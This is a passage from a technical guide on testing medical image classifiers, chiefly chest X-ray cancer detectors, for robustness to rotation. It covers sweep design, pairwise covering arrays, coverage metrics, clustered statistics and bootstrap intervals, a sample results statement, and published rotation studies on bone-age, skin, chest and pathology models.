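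Both studies are old, and their networks classified everyday photographs and digits. Their lesson for sweep design probably still applies because it comes from the geometry of the problem. Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so a team can test the whole range without a clever search. Adaptive search becomes more attractive when there are many kinds of change. It can find failures, but its failure rate overstates how often the classifier fails because it targets conditions likely to cause them.

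A newer way to save runs is to stop each test early. *TestifAI*, published in 2026, runs the classifier on batches of 100 images and stops once its accuracy has settled over the last three batches. The rule is most useful with thousands of images. In a sweep of 400 X-rays, it could skip at most the last 100 at each angle, and the result would be less certain.

### Combining rotation with other changes

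A bedside X-ray may be tilted, blurred by the patient's breathing and low in contrast all at once. Hawkins and colleagues require verification evidence to cover combinations of conditions as well as single ones, and point out that difficult combinations are rare in development data.

Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, a classifier must recognise 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, but ask the team to identify the gaps and explain why they do not undermine the safety argument.

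Now take three changes to an X-ray, such as zoom, contrast and blur, at six levels each, where the lowest level means no change. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations:

- 1 with no change
- 15 with one change (3 changes × 5 levels)
- 75 with two changes (3 pairs × 5 × 5)
- 125 with all three (5 × 5 × 5)

If the order of the changes matters, the total rises to 916. A team can avoid this increase by fixing one order that matches how the changes occur in the clinic. For instance, tilt and motion blur arise during the exposure, before any software adjusts the contrast.

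Testing all 216 combinations at each of the 31 angles gives 6,696 settings, or about 2.7 million runs on 400 X-rays. At 20 images per second, this takes a day and a half. Adding one more change at six levels would extend it to nine days, and adding two would extend it to eight weeks.

A pairwise covering array is a much smaller set of tests than the full set of combinations, but every level of each change is still paired with every level of each other change at least once. The table shows one for three levels each of rotation, contrast and blur. Each cell is one test and gives its level of blur.

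| Rotation | Low contrast | Normal contrast | High contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° clockwise | No blur | Mild blur | Strong blur |
| None | Mild blur | Strong blur | No blur |
| 15° anticlockwise | Strong blur | No blur | Mild blur |

These nine tests include all 27 pairs of levels, such as strong blur with high contrast, whereas testing every combination of all three changes would take 27 tests. The unaltered image is not among the nine, so the team should add it as a baseline. For three changes at six levels each, a pairwise array needs 36 tests instead of 216.

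The same idea works with all 31 angles. At each angle, the team runs six tests that together use every level of zoom, contrast and blur once, and it changes how the levels are combined from one angle to the next. This covers every pair. It requires 186 settings and 74,400 runs, six times as many as the plain sweep, and takes about an hour.

Pairwise testing can miss failures that occur only when three changes are combined. In the table, low contrast and strong blur occur together only with anticlockwise rotation, so the nine tests can't show whether the classifier fails when both occur with clockwise rotation.

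The method assumes that most failures involve only one or two conditions. This assumption is less convincing for a classifier than for ordinary software, where a particular pair of settings may trigger a bug. A classifier may lose a little accuracy with each change and fall below its threshold only when three changes are combined. In the five classification tasks that *TestifAI* studied, accuracy generally fell further, and varied more, as the number of changes increased.

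### Predicting the combinations that nobody ran

*TestifAI* also estimates the results of untested combinations. It runs every test with no more than two changes, then uses the results to predict the outcomes of tests with three or four. For three changes at six levels each, it runs 91 tests and predicts the other 125.

If the changes act independently, the prediction could be the product of the classifier's scores under each change. *TestifAI* gives the example of a classifier that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes, so the estimate for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. This formula counts the classifier's ordinary errors three times, so a classifier with 95% sensitivity that no change affects would get an estimate of 86% instead of 95%. The correction is to divide each score by the sensitivity on unaltered images, multiply the results together,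 and then multiply by that sensitivity once.

The experiments used a different method that does not assume independence. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 100), on the results of the tests with up to two changes. They then compared its predictions with the results of running every combination on handwritten digits, small photographs, street scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions.

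The error in average accuracy over groups of combinations was below 7% overall. The largest error in a group where all three changes were moderate to severe was 10.9 percentage points. Skipping the 125 tests saved 58% of the runs. Early stopping raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on four of the five tasks, but did not increase it on the fifth.

For single combinations, more than 90% of the errors were at most 10 percentage points. That figure includes the tests the forest was trained on, which it naturally reproduced well. If all the larger errors fell among the 125 predicted tests, up to about 17% of them would be off by more than 10 points.

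With errors of this size, a predicted sensitivity of 93% does not show that a classifier meets a 90% requirement. The predictions are more useful for choosing which combinations to test next, starting with those the forest predicts will fall near or below the threshold. *TestifAI* reports that adding some three-way tests improved its four-way predictions, and warns that the method can give wrong predictions when three changes interact in a way that pairs do not reveal. None of its experiments used rotation or medical images, so a team would first have to check the predictions against a sample of its own three-way tests.

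Combinations are also more likely to make an image unreadable. *TestifAI* screens for unreadable images by scoring how much each altered image differs from its original, but some images with the same score were recognisable and others were not. The clinician's review of the test images should therefore include some of the severe combinations.

### What a coverage figure counts

Coverage is the share of a stated space of conditions that a test set exercises. This share depends on how the team divides the space, so the same test set can have high or low coverage.

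| Tests | What the figure counts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep in 1-degree steps | Whole-degree angles | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| The same sweep | Half-degree angles | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Pairwise array for three changes at six levels | Pairs of levels | 108 of 108 (100%) |
| The same array | Full combinations | 36 of 216 (17%) |

Each figure depends on the assumption that one test represents everything in its cell. In a sweep, a correct answer at 7 degrees represents the angles around 7. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) states this assumption explicitly and tests how useful such coverage is. (This is Heather Hawkins, not the Richard Hawkins of AMLAS.) Hawkins and Alexander described driving situations by three distances, such as the distance from the car to its target, and divided each into six levels that they call arbitrary. They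 planted seven faults in the car's software and compared random tests with tests chosen to fill empty cells.

With the same computing time, the chosen tests covered about 80% of the 216 cells and the random tests covered 36%. Both sets found all seven faults. Tests chosen for coverage revealed an average of 5.05 faults each, compared with 4.50 for random tests. In a further experiment, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often the tests found faults.

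The planted faults were easy to find, and the car had accidents in about a third of runs even without them, so the experiment may understate the value of coverage. Still, it shows that a team can more than double its coverage and learn little more. For rotation, covering every degree is justified only if the classifier's answers change from one degree to the next, and the half-degree check described above can show whether they do.

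### Whether neuron coverage predicts robustness

Neuron coverage looks inside the classifier instead of at the test conditions. A neural network consists of many small units, or neurons, each of which turns its inputs into a number. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen level for at least one test image:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed the level at least once ÷ all neurons

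A tool called DeepXplore introduced the idea in 2017, adapting it from code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Researchers have since proposed many variants, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists criteria from 2017 to 2024. Some count combinations of active neurons, and others measure how much of each neuron's range the tests reach. Hawkins and colleagues list DeepXplore as an example of verification evidence. They say that the comparison with ordinary software is not strict, but that the technique can identify unusual inputs.

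Untested code may contain an undetected mistake. An inactive neuron is much less concerning, because a network's behaviour depends on how its neurons act together. The percentage of neurons activated also doesn't show which angles were tested. A set of upright X-rays might activate 95% of the neurons without testing the classifier on any tilted images.

Several studies have looked for a link between neuron coverage and robustness. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared the two across networks trained on digits and small photographs. Higher coverage was weakly correlated with lower robustness, with coefficients between −0.16 and −0.29. The study estimated robustness as the size of the change in pixel values a network can withstand, so the result does not directly concern rotation.

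Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that tests with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower set of answers. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated earlier experiments and found that a search guided by coverage revealed fewer defects than a gradient search.

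These results don't explain why coverage-guided tools succeeded early on. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the tools found failures because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that high coverage contributed little. An experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) fits this explanation. The researchers tested person detectors with and without coverage metrics, then retrained them on the failures. Robustness improved in both cases, with no significant difference between them.

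Defenders of the approach argue that the early criteria counted the wrong things. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, propose a criterion that focuses on the parts of the network that matter most to its decisions, and report that it helps assess how varied a test set is. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept the finding that coverage of single neurons has little to do with the quality of a test set. They replace it with NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer of neurons vary together, and report that it is promising for discovering errors.

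Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question how the NLC experiments ranked test sets from worse to better, since the measure's apparent success depends on that ranking. They also found that NLC can change when the same images arrive in a different order, and that it can fall when testers add images, so a team could add 12,000 rotated X-rays to its 400 originals and get a lower coverage score.

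## Scoring the results and stating their uncertainty

A rotation sweep produces a table with a row for each X-ray and a column for each angle. In the running example, the table has 400 rows and 31 columns, and each of its 12,400 cells records whether the classifier found the cancer. The team can summarise this table in several ways, which differ in what they measure and how precise they are.

### Reading the table

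An invented sweep of five X-rays at five angles shows where each figure comes from.

| X-ray | 15° clockwise | 8° clockwise | Upright | 8° anticlockwise | 15° anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| 2 | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| 3 | Missed | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| 4 | Missed | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| 5 | Found | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |

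The columns give the sensitivity at each angle: 60%, 80%, 80%, 100% and 80%. Sensitivity is lowest at 15 degrees clockwise. The rows give the share of X-rays that the classifier gets right at every angle, which is 40% because X-rays 3, 4 and 5 each have at least one miss.

To calculate the share of changed answers, the team compares the classifier's answer for each of the 20 rotated copies with its answer for the upright image in the same row. Six answers (30%) differ. In three of them, the classifier missed a cancer it had found in the upright image, and in the other three, all from X-ray 5, it found a cancer it had missed in the upright image. The team should count the two kinds of change separately, because only the first is a failure of tolerance.

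### Which X-rays belong in the denominator

Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, applied the all-angles criterion to two traffic-sign classifiers, but they divided by the number of photographs each network got right before rotation, since a photograph it already gets wrong cannot be robust. By that rule, the five X-rays above score 2 out of 4 (50%) instead of 2 out of 5 (40%).

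The choice can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. The figures below are invented.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found upright | 380 of 400 | 300 of 400 |
| Cancers found at every angle | 352 | 291 |
| Share of those found upright | 92.6% | 97.0% |
| Share of all 400 | 88.0% | 72.8% |

Classifier B loses fewer of its detections to rotation, but it fails on 109 patients at some angle, compared with 48 for classifier A. A safety requirement covers all 400 patients, so its score needs all of them in the denominator. The narrower score is useful to developers measuring how much harm rotation does. It is also less sensitive to errors in the source labels, because a good classifier's output will usually differ from a wrong label even before rotation, which excludes the image from the score.

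Berghoff and colleagues' scores also show that robustness to two changes together can't be worked out from robustness to each. One network scored 94.7% on shifted signs and 93.0% on rescaled signs, so at most 12.3% of the signs failed either test. With shifting and rescaling combined, it scored 85.5%, a failure rate of 14.5%, so at least 2.2% of the signs failed only under the combination.

### Why 31 rotations are not 31 patients

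If the classifier finds the cancer in all 12,400 images, the bound for an error-free label review, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), applies here too, with n as the number of patients. For 400 patients, it puts the failure rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. Using 12,400 for n would lower the bound to 0.024%, but it would wrongly treat the 31 images of each cancer as independent tests. A large tumour that is obvious in one image is still obvious when the image is rotated by 7 degrees.

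The extra runs do strengthen the claim, because the 0.75% bound now covers the share of patients whom the classifier would miss at one or more of the 31 angles, instead of at one particular angle.

When there are some failures, the loss of information depends on how closely the answers for one patient resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this on a scale that runs from 0 (no more alike than answers for different patients) to 1 (always the same). If the classifier misses 6% of images overall and ρ is 0.9, then an X-ray it misses at one angle has about a 91% chance of being a miss at another. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* gives the standard formula for groups of m related observations:

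design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs they are worth.

| ρ | Design effect for m = 31 | Worth of 12,400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12,400 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1,240 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 443 |
| 1 | 31 | 400 |

This correction applies to averages over all the angles. Sensitivity at 7 degrees counts each X-ray only once, so it needs correction only if some patients contributed several X-rays.

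The same problem arises in tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, discusses a test of 250 school mathematics problems, each given in many languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. Grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. Two rotations of an X-ray are probably more alike than two translations of a problem, so assuming independence in a sweep could easily understate the standard error by more. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions, which for the sweep would be "400 patients, 12,400 runs".

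Medical studies sometimes lack the information needed for this correction. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* counted every image as a separate observation because its archive did not link images to patients. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* also lacked patient identifiers, so the researchers tried a range of group sizes and correlations, and recorded how strong the correlation would have to be before each result lost statistical significance. A rotation team always knows which copies came from which X-ray, but it might need this partial remedy if its source images came from an anonymised archive.

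### Resampling by patient

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, note that the FDA requires these intervals when companies submit AI-enabled devices. For a simple proportion, such as 372 cancers found out of 400, standard formulas exist, including the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals. For figures that use several angles at once, resampling is easier:

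1. Draw 400 patients at random from the 400 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all 31 answers for each patient drawn.
3. Recalculate every figure of interest.
4. Repeat 2,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each figure as the ends of its interval.

*Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) uses this method, the patient-cluster bootstrap, with 2,000 resamples. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* uses 5,000. The second step matters most because drawing from the 12,400 images separately would split up each patient's answers and make the interval too narrow. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* explains that in radiology, chance determines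 which patients enter a study but not which lesions a given patient has. In a sweep, the team likewise fixes the angles, and only the patients vary.

Suppose average sensitivity over the 31 angles is 94.0% and ρ is 0.9. Treating all the runs as independent gives an interval of 93.6% to 94.4%. Resampling by patient gives roughly 92% to 96%, about five times as wide.

If the classifier is right in every cell, it is also right in every resample, so the resampling interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. André and colleagues warn that such intervals hide the uncertainty about unobserved cases. The team should then use the exact bound of 0.75% instead. Small test sets cause a milder problem. *Position* (2025) argues against intervals that use the normal approximation, including Miller's version for grouped questions, when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The relevant count here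 is the number of patients, so a test on 40 X-rays is still too small for these intervals, even with 31 rotations.

To measure the drop between two angles, the team should compare each patient's results at both angles. Suppose the classifier finds 380 of 400 cancers upright and 372 at 15 degrees clockwise, a drop of 2.0 percentage points. If these were separate groups of patients, the 95% interval for the drop would run from −1.3 to 5.3 points, which includes zero. Because they are the same patients, the interval depends on how many results changed. If 11 cancers found upright were missed at 15 degrees and 3 missed upright were found, the interval is 0.2 to 3.8 points. Miller recommends the same pairing for comparing two models on one set of questions.

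### Passing at every angle and finding the worst one

The requirement in the running example allows at most 10% missed cancers, at 95% confidence, at each of the 31 angles. With 400 patients, the classifier can miss no more than 29 at any angle, because at 30 misses the upper bound on the miss rate is just above 10%.

The 5% limit on each test needs no correction for the number of tests, because the classifier must pass all 31. A "pass" verdict can be wrong only if the classifier truly falls short at one or more angles, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test at any such angle. Having to pass the other 30 tests as well can only lower that chance. A stricter limit would be needed if passing a single test were enough, since the classifier would then have 31 chances of a fluke.

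Good classifiers can fail a test that requires a pass at every angle. If true sensitivity is 94% at every angle, the chance of passing at a single angle, with 29 misses or fewer, is 87%. The chance of passing at all 31 would still be 87% if the classifier always missed the same patients, but less than 2% if its misses at different angles were unrelated. Real sweeps fall between these two cases. At a true sensitivity of 96%, the chance of passing at all 31 angles is at least 97% in either case. A team that expects its classifier to be only slightly better than the requirement should therefore collect more patients, because adding angles makes a pass less likely.

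Reporting the worst angle as a finding can mislead, because the lowest of 31 measured figures is low partly by chance. If true sensitivity were 94% at every angle and results at different angles were unrelated, the lowest figure would still average about 91.6%, and the team might report a weakness at an angle that has none. If the worst angle keeps changing from one resample to the next, the team cannot tell from the data which angle is worst.

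The bias is worse for an angle that the team found by searching around failures. To estimate the real sensitivity at that angle, the team needs X-rays from new patients, because running the same 400 again would usually reproduce the same answers.

### When the angle is left to chance

Research on probabilistic robustness asks how likely a model is to fail when its input changes at random. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, contrasts this with the worst-case question of whether any failure exists, and argues that for safety it is often enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. For X-ray i, with c(i, θ) equal to 1 when the classifier is right at angle θ and p(θ) the probability of that angle, the measure is:

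R(i) = the sum over all θ of p(θ) × c(i, θ)

Averaging R(i) over all the X-rays gives the random-angle criterion. Zhao's own definition instead measures whether predictions are preserved. *PRoA* (Zhang and Ruan, 2022) provides a method for putting statistical bounds on the probability of failure under changes such as colour shifts and geometric transformations.

The choice of p(θ) can affect R for a single X-ray even more than it affects the average. If the classifier misses a cancer only at the five angles from 11 to 15 degrees clockwise, R is 84% when all 31 angles are equally likely, but 99% when only 1 X-ray in 100 is rotated that far clockwise.

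Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, note that the distribution is rarely known in practice, and propose taking the lowest score over a set of plausible distributions. Their method trains a model to find the distribution that gives the lowest score, and they tested it on small photographs. When only one angle varies, a team can calculate the lowest score by hand. Suppose sensitivity is 95% for rotations up to 10 degrees and 91% beyond that, and the hospital knows only that between 1% and 20% of its X-rays are rotated by more than 10 degrees. Average sensitivity then lies between 94.2% and 95.0%, so the cautious figure to report is 94.2%.

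Taken to the limit, this approach links the three pass criteria. If the tilts could follow any distribution but were independent of the patient, the lowest possible score would be the sensitivity at the worst angle. If the tilt could also depend on the patient, the lowest score would be the share of X-rays that the classifier gets right at every angle.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applied the measure to two common networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using PathMNIST, a collection of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine categories. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the unaltered test images correctly, and ResNet-50 classified more of them correctly. The table gives the probability of a correct answer under some of the changes.

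| Change | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Higher brightness | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Lower brightness | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

The drops are large, and the more accurate network was not always more robust. But the study's six kinds of change did not include rotation, even though tissue slides have no natural upright orientation. The paper refers to an earlier benchmark for its protocol and does not give the distribution of strengths for each change. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a figure of 40% under motion blur how often blur would cause an error there.

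### Keeping the test independent

All these calculations assume that the test patients are new to the classifier. Dividing the images by patient before rotating them prevents the most obvious leak, but there are others. A forum thread, *references for independence of training and testing data sets for device validation*, quotes an FDA principle that lists the patient, the data acquisition method and the site as possible sources of dependence. If every image comes from one hospital, the classifier may have learned characteristics of that hospital's equipment, and testing it on new patients from the same hospital would not reveal this.

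Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent the more critical the model is. Independence can mean using data from different hospitals, or verification engineers from a separate team or organisation. They also ask for a log of the steps taken to keep the verification data from the developers. They are concerned that developers who can see a failing image can correct the model's output for that image without fixing the underlying weakness.

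The same thing can happen without anyone seeing an image. Suppose a classifier's true sensitivity at 15 degrees is exactly 90%, which gives it about a 4% chance of passing at that angle by luck. If the developers submit five equally poor versions, the chance that at least one passes can reach 17%. After a failed sweep, the verification team could describe the problem in general terms ("sensitivity falls beyond 12 degrees clockwise"), withhold the list of patients, and test the next version on new ones. If new patients are scarce, the team should at least report how many versions it has tested on the same set.

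A test set of new patients can still contain rotations like those the classifier saw in training. Berghoff and colleagues trained both of their networks on images of signs that they had randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees. Both networks scored at least 93.9% on rotation, but small changes to many pixels at once defeated one network on about half the images and the other on nearly all. They found that robustness partly reflected what the training had included.

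Training on rotated images is legitimate, and a good score afterwards is evidence that the training worked on new patients. It is weaker evidence that the classifier tolerates tilt in general, because it was trained on rotations made by the same software. The results should therefore state the angles, interpolation and filler used in training. If the sweep used the same settings, a second sweep with different rotation software would show whether the score depends on them.

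### A model results statement

The statement below is for the running example. Its results are invented, but they are consistent with one another and with the calculations above.

> The classifier met the rotation requirement for sensitivity, which allows at most 10% missed cancers, at 95% confidence, at each whole-degree rotation from 15 degrees anticlockwise to 15 degrees clockwise. We tested 400 frontal chest X-rays of adults with lung cancer, one per patient, at 31 angles (12,400 runs), and excluded none. Sensitivity was lowest at 15 degrees clockwise, where the classifier found 372 of 400 cancers (93.0%, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of 90.5%). Upright, it found 380 (95.0%). We chose to compare these two angles before the test, and the drop was 2.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.8). The classifier found the cancer at all 31 angles in 352 patients (88.0%, interval 84% to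 91%), at some angles in 31 and at none in 17. Across the 12,000 rotated copies, 152 upright detections became misses and 28 upright misses became detections. If all 31 angles are equally likely, average sensitivity is 94.0% (interval 92% to 96%, from 2,000 resamples of patients), but we have not measured how often each angle occurs in the hospital. We rotated the stored images with bilinear interpolation and black filler. The developers had trained the classifier on rotations of up to 15 degrees made with the same settings, using other patients from other hospitals. They had no access to our images, and this was the first version we tested on them. A separate report covers false alarms on X-rays without cancer.

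## What rotation tests have found in medical image models

Few published studies report rotation results in as much detail as the statement above, and some robustness tests leave rotation out. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) altered the brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma (the balance of mid-tones) of chest X-rays and skin images, but did not rotate them. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of models that link medical images with text, covers noise, blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation, but not rotation. Most of the rotation evidence comes from hand X-rays, skin lesions, chest X-rays and tissue slides.

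### Early tests on hand X-rays and skin lesions

In 2017, the Radiological Society of North America held a contest for software that estimates a child's bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity, from a hand X-ray. In *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) describe the winning model and the stress test they published on it in 2024. They used two public collections, each with more than 1,200 hand X-rays, and altered the images by rotating and mirroring them, inverting light and dark, and changing the brightness, contrast and resolution. They explain in Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* that they included orientation because clinical practice has no standard for it.

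The model did well on the unaltered images from both collections, but many of the alterations raised its error significantly. Health Imaging reported that many of the errors would have changed a diagnosis. Santomartino and colleagues list rotation among the changes the model did not handle robustly. Their record gives no angles and no separate error for rotation, so it provides little evidence about small tilts.

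Horst, Erickson and Faghani (2024), in *Iterations on a Classic*, trained a newer bone-age model on 12,611 hand X-rays with random rotations, flips, shifts, scaling and noise. On 1,425 validation images with the same kinds of random change, the model's average error was 5.6 months. They compare this with a published 6.8 months for the contest winner, but do not state whether that figure comes from altered images. The same software altered the training and validation images. The reported error is a single average over all the changes, so it cannot show how the model handled rotation.

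In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) warned that people could manipulate medical AI by altering its inputs, for instance to win insurance payments. One figure shows a mole that software labels benign until someone rotates the photograph, but it is only an illustration. Finlayson and colleagues cite tests by Engstrom and colleagues on digits and everyday photographs as evidence that rotation can work as an attack. Their own attack on a skin classifier used faint noise. They call rotation an ethical grey area because a dermatologist could hold the camera at any angle, so an honest user could also produce a harmful angle by accident.

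Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained classifiers that distinguished melanoma from harmless moles in skin images about as well as dermatologists did. They rotated and mirrored the test images and changed their brightness and contrast. In one test set of 101 lesions from veterans referred for remote diagnosis, the main classifier gave inconsistent answers on 16 (15.8%, 95% interval about 10% to 24%). Across all the test sets, such changes led to wrong answers on 6.5% to 22% of lesions. These figures combine all four kinds of change, so they don't give a failure rate for rotation alone.

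Most scores changed little. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was 0.014, while the threshold for the veterans' images was 0.209. The answers that changed therefore probably came from lesions that already scored near the threshold, and from a few whose scores changed unusually far.

Young and colleagues also had several ordinary photographs of some lesions taken during the same visit. The classifier gave inconsistent answers for 24 of 79 such lesions (30%), about twice the share for the software changes. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because repeated photographs also differ in distance, lighting and focus.

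### Chest X-rays

*MedProbCLIP* (Elallaf, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent rotation test on chest X-rays. The researchers tested how well four models match X-rays to written reports in MIMIC-CXR. Each model receives an X-ray and ranks the reports in the test set by how well they fit it. The researchers recorded how often the X-ray's own report ranked first, or in the top 5, 10 or 100. They then rotated the X-rays by increasing amounts and expressed each result as a share of the model's score on upright X-rays.

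| Model | Own report first, upright | Own report in first ten, upright | Under rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedProbCLIP | 21.0% | 58.9% | Declines more slowly than CXR-CLIP and PCME++ in most settings |
| CXR-CLIP | 17.1% | 55.0% | Declines faster than MedProbCLIP in most settings |
| CLIP | 14.3% | 44.3% | Competitive at the largest angles |
| PCME++ | 12.5% | 40.6% | Declines faster than MedProbCLIP in most settings |

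All four models did worse as the rotation angle grew. MedProbCLIP, which represents each image and report as a range of possibilities instead of a single point, was the most consistent overall. Elallaf and colleagues attribute CLIP's good results at large angles to its earlier training on everyday photographs, but this is doubtful because all four models started from the same pretrained weights.

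Relative scores can also favour a weak model. If rotation cut MedProbCLIP's first-place rate from 21.0% to 16.8%, it would keep 80% of its upright score. If CLIP fell from 14.3% to 12.2%, it would keep 85% and look more robust while still finding fewer reports. (Both falls are invented.)

A matching test is also a poor measure of diagnostic ability, because two patients with similar tumours may have nearly identical reports. A model that picks the wrong patient's report fails even if it recognised the disease. The researchers did test whether the models could name 13 findings, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lung, but reported those results only for unaltered X-rays.

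*Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) uses rotation for a different purpose, as a warning that a model may be wrong about an X-ray. The method rotates each X-ray by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions. A network called RAD-DINO, trained on chest X-rays, turns the upright image and each rotated copy into a list of 768 numbers, known as a representation. If z₀ is the representation of the upright image and z_t that of a rotated copy, the risk score is:

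s = the sum, over the four rotations, of the distance between z_t and z₀

A high score means that rotation greatly changes the network's internal representation of the X-ray. The tested angles include the exact limit in the running example, but the score does not measure whether a classifier's diagnosis changes at that limit. Results from tissue slides give reason to doubt that changes in representation and changes in diagnosis are closely related.

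### Tissue slides

Pathology slides have no natural orientation, so software that reads them should give the same answer at any angle. Most newer systems use a foundation model, a large network that learns from unlabelled images, and developers train a small classifier on its representations. A slide is too large to process at once, so the software divides it into small square tiles.

Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, tested twelve of these models on tiles from 363 kidney cancer slides. They rotated each tile through a full circle in 15-degree steps. For each tile, they found the ten most similar tiles before rotation and the ten most similar after it, then calculated how many tiles were in both groups. The average overlap ranged from 53% for Virchow to 85% for PathDino.

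The overlap was lowest at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, and Elphick and colleagues suggest that differences in the tile corners were responsible. The formula for empty corners supports this, since rotation leaves 10% of a square frame without original content at 15 degrees, 17% at 45 and none at 90. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the corners rather than the model's handling of orientation.

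In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) avoided the corner problem by using only quarter turns and mirror images, which give eight versions of each tile. They compared the classifier's answer on the original tile with its answer under test-time augmentation, which here means averaging its outputs over all eight versions. They tested nine foundation models for tissue slides and six general models trained on everyday photographs.

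| Test images | Same answer, tissue models | Same answer, general models | Corrected answers per new error, tissue models | Corrected answers per new error, general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 tissue classes from many organs | 95.6% | 83.0% | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| Bowel tissue, standardised stain colours | 98.7% | 96.2% | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| Bowel tissue, original stain colours | 97.2% | 93.1% | 1.38 | 1.35 |
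| Bowel polyps | 96.5% | 92.7% | 1.06 | 1.48 |

On average across the four sets, the tissue models kept their answer 97.0% of the time and the general models 91.2%. The share of tiles that get the same answer in all eight versions is probably lower, because a classifier that changes its answer on two of the eight can still agree with the average.

The tissue models were more stable than the general models because tiles lay farther from the boundary between one answer and another, not because their representations ignored orientation. The researchers measured the similarity between the eight representations of a tile, where 1 means that all eight point in the same direction. The tissue models averaged 0.953 and the general models 0.942. On the 31-class set, the eight representations were spread widely enough to reach the boundary for 9.9% of tiles with the tissue models and 33.9% with the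 general models.

Chen and colleagues then checked which measurements could predict a changed answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance from the boundary scored 0.95, but the similarity of the representations scored only 0.57. This is evidence against using the size of the shift alone as a warning, as the chest X-ray risk score does. It is not conclusive, because that score is meant to flag wrong answers, not changed ones, and uses smaller rotations of a different kind of image. A hospital could compare both signals on its own X-rays by recording each cancer score's distance from the threshold alongside the shift.

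Changed answers on single tiles had little effect on whole-slide results. When software combined hundreds or thousands of tiles into one result per lymph-node slide, averaging over the eight versions changed the AUC by no more than about 0.003. A classifier that reads a whole chest X-ray in one pass has no other tile results to offset a wrong answer.

Orientation was also a smaller problem than colour. Without standardised stain colours, the tissue models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy in each category) fell by about 7 percentage points on the bowel images. Averaging over the eight versions recovered about 0.3 percentage points.

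### Image-and-text models and upside-down pictures

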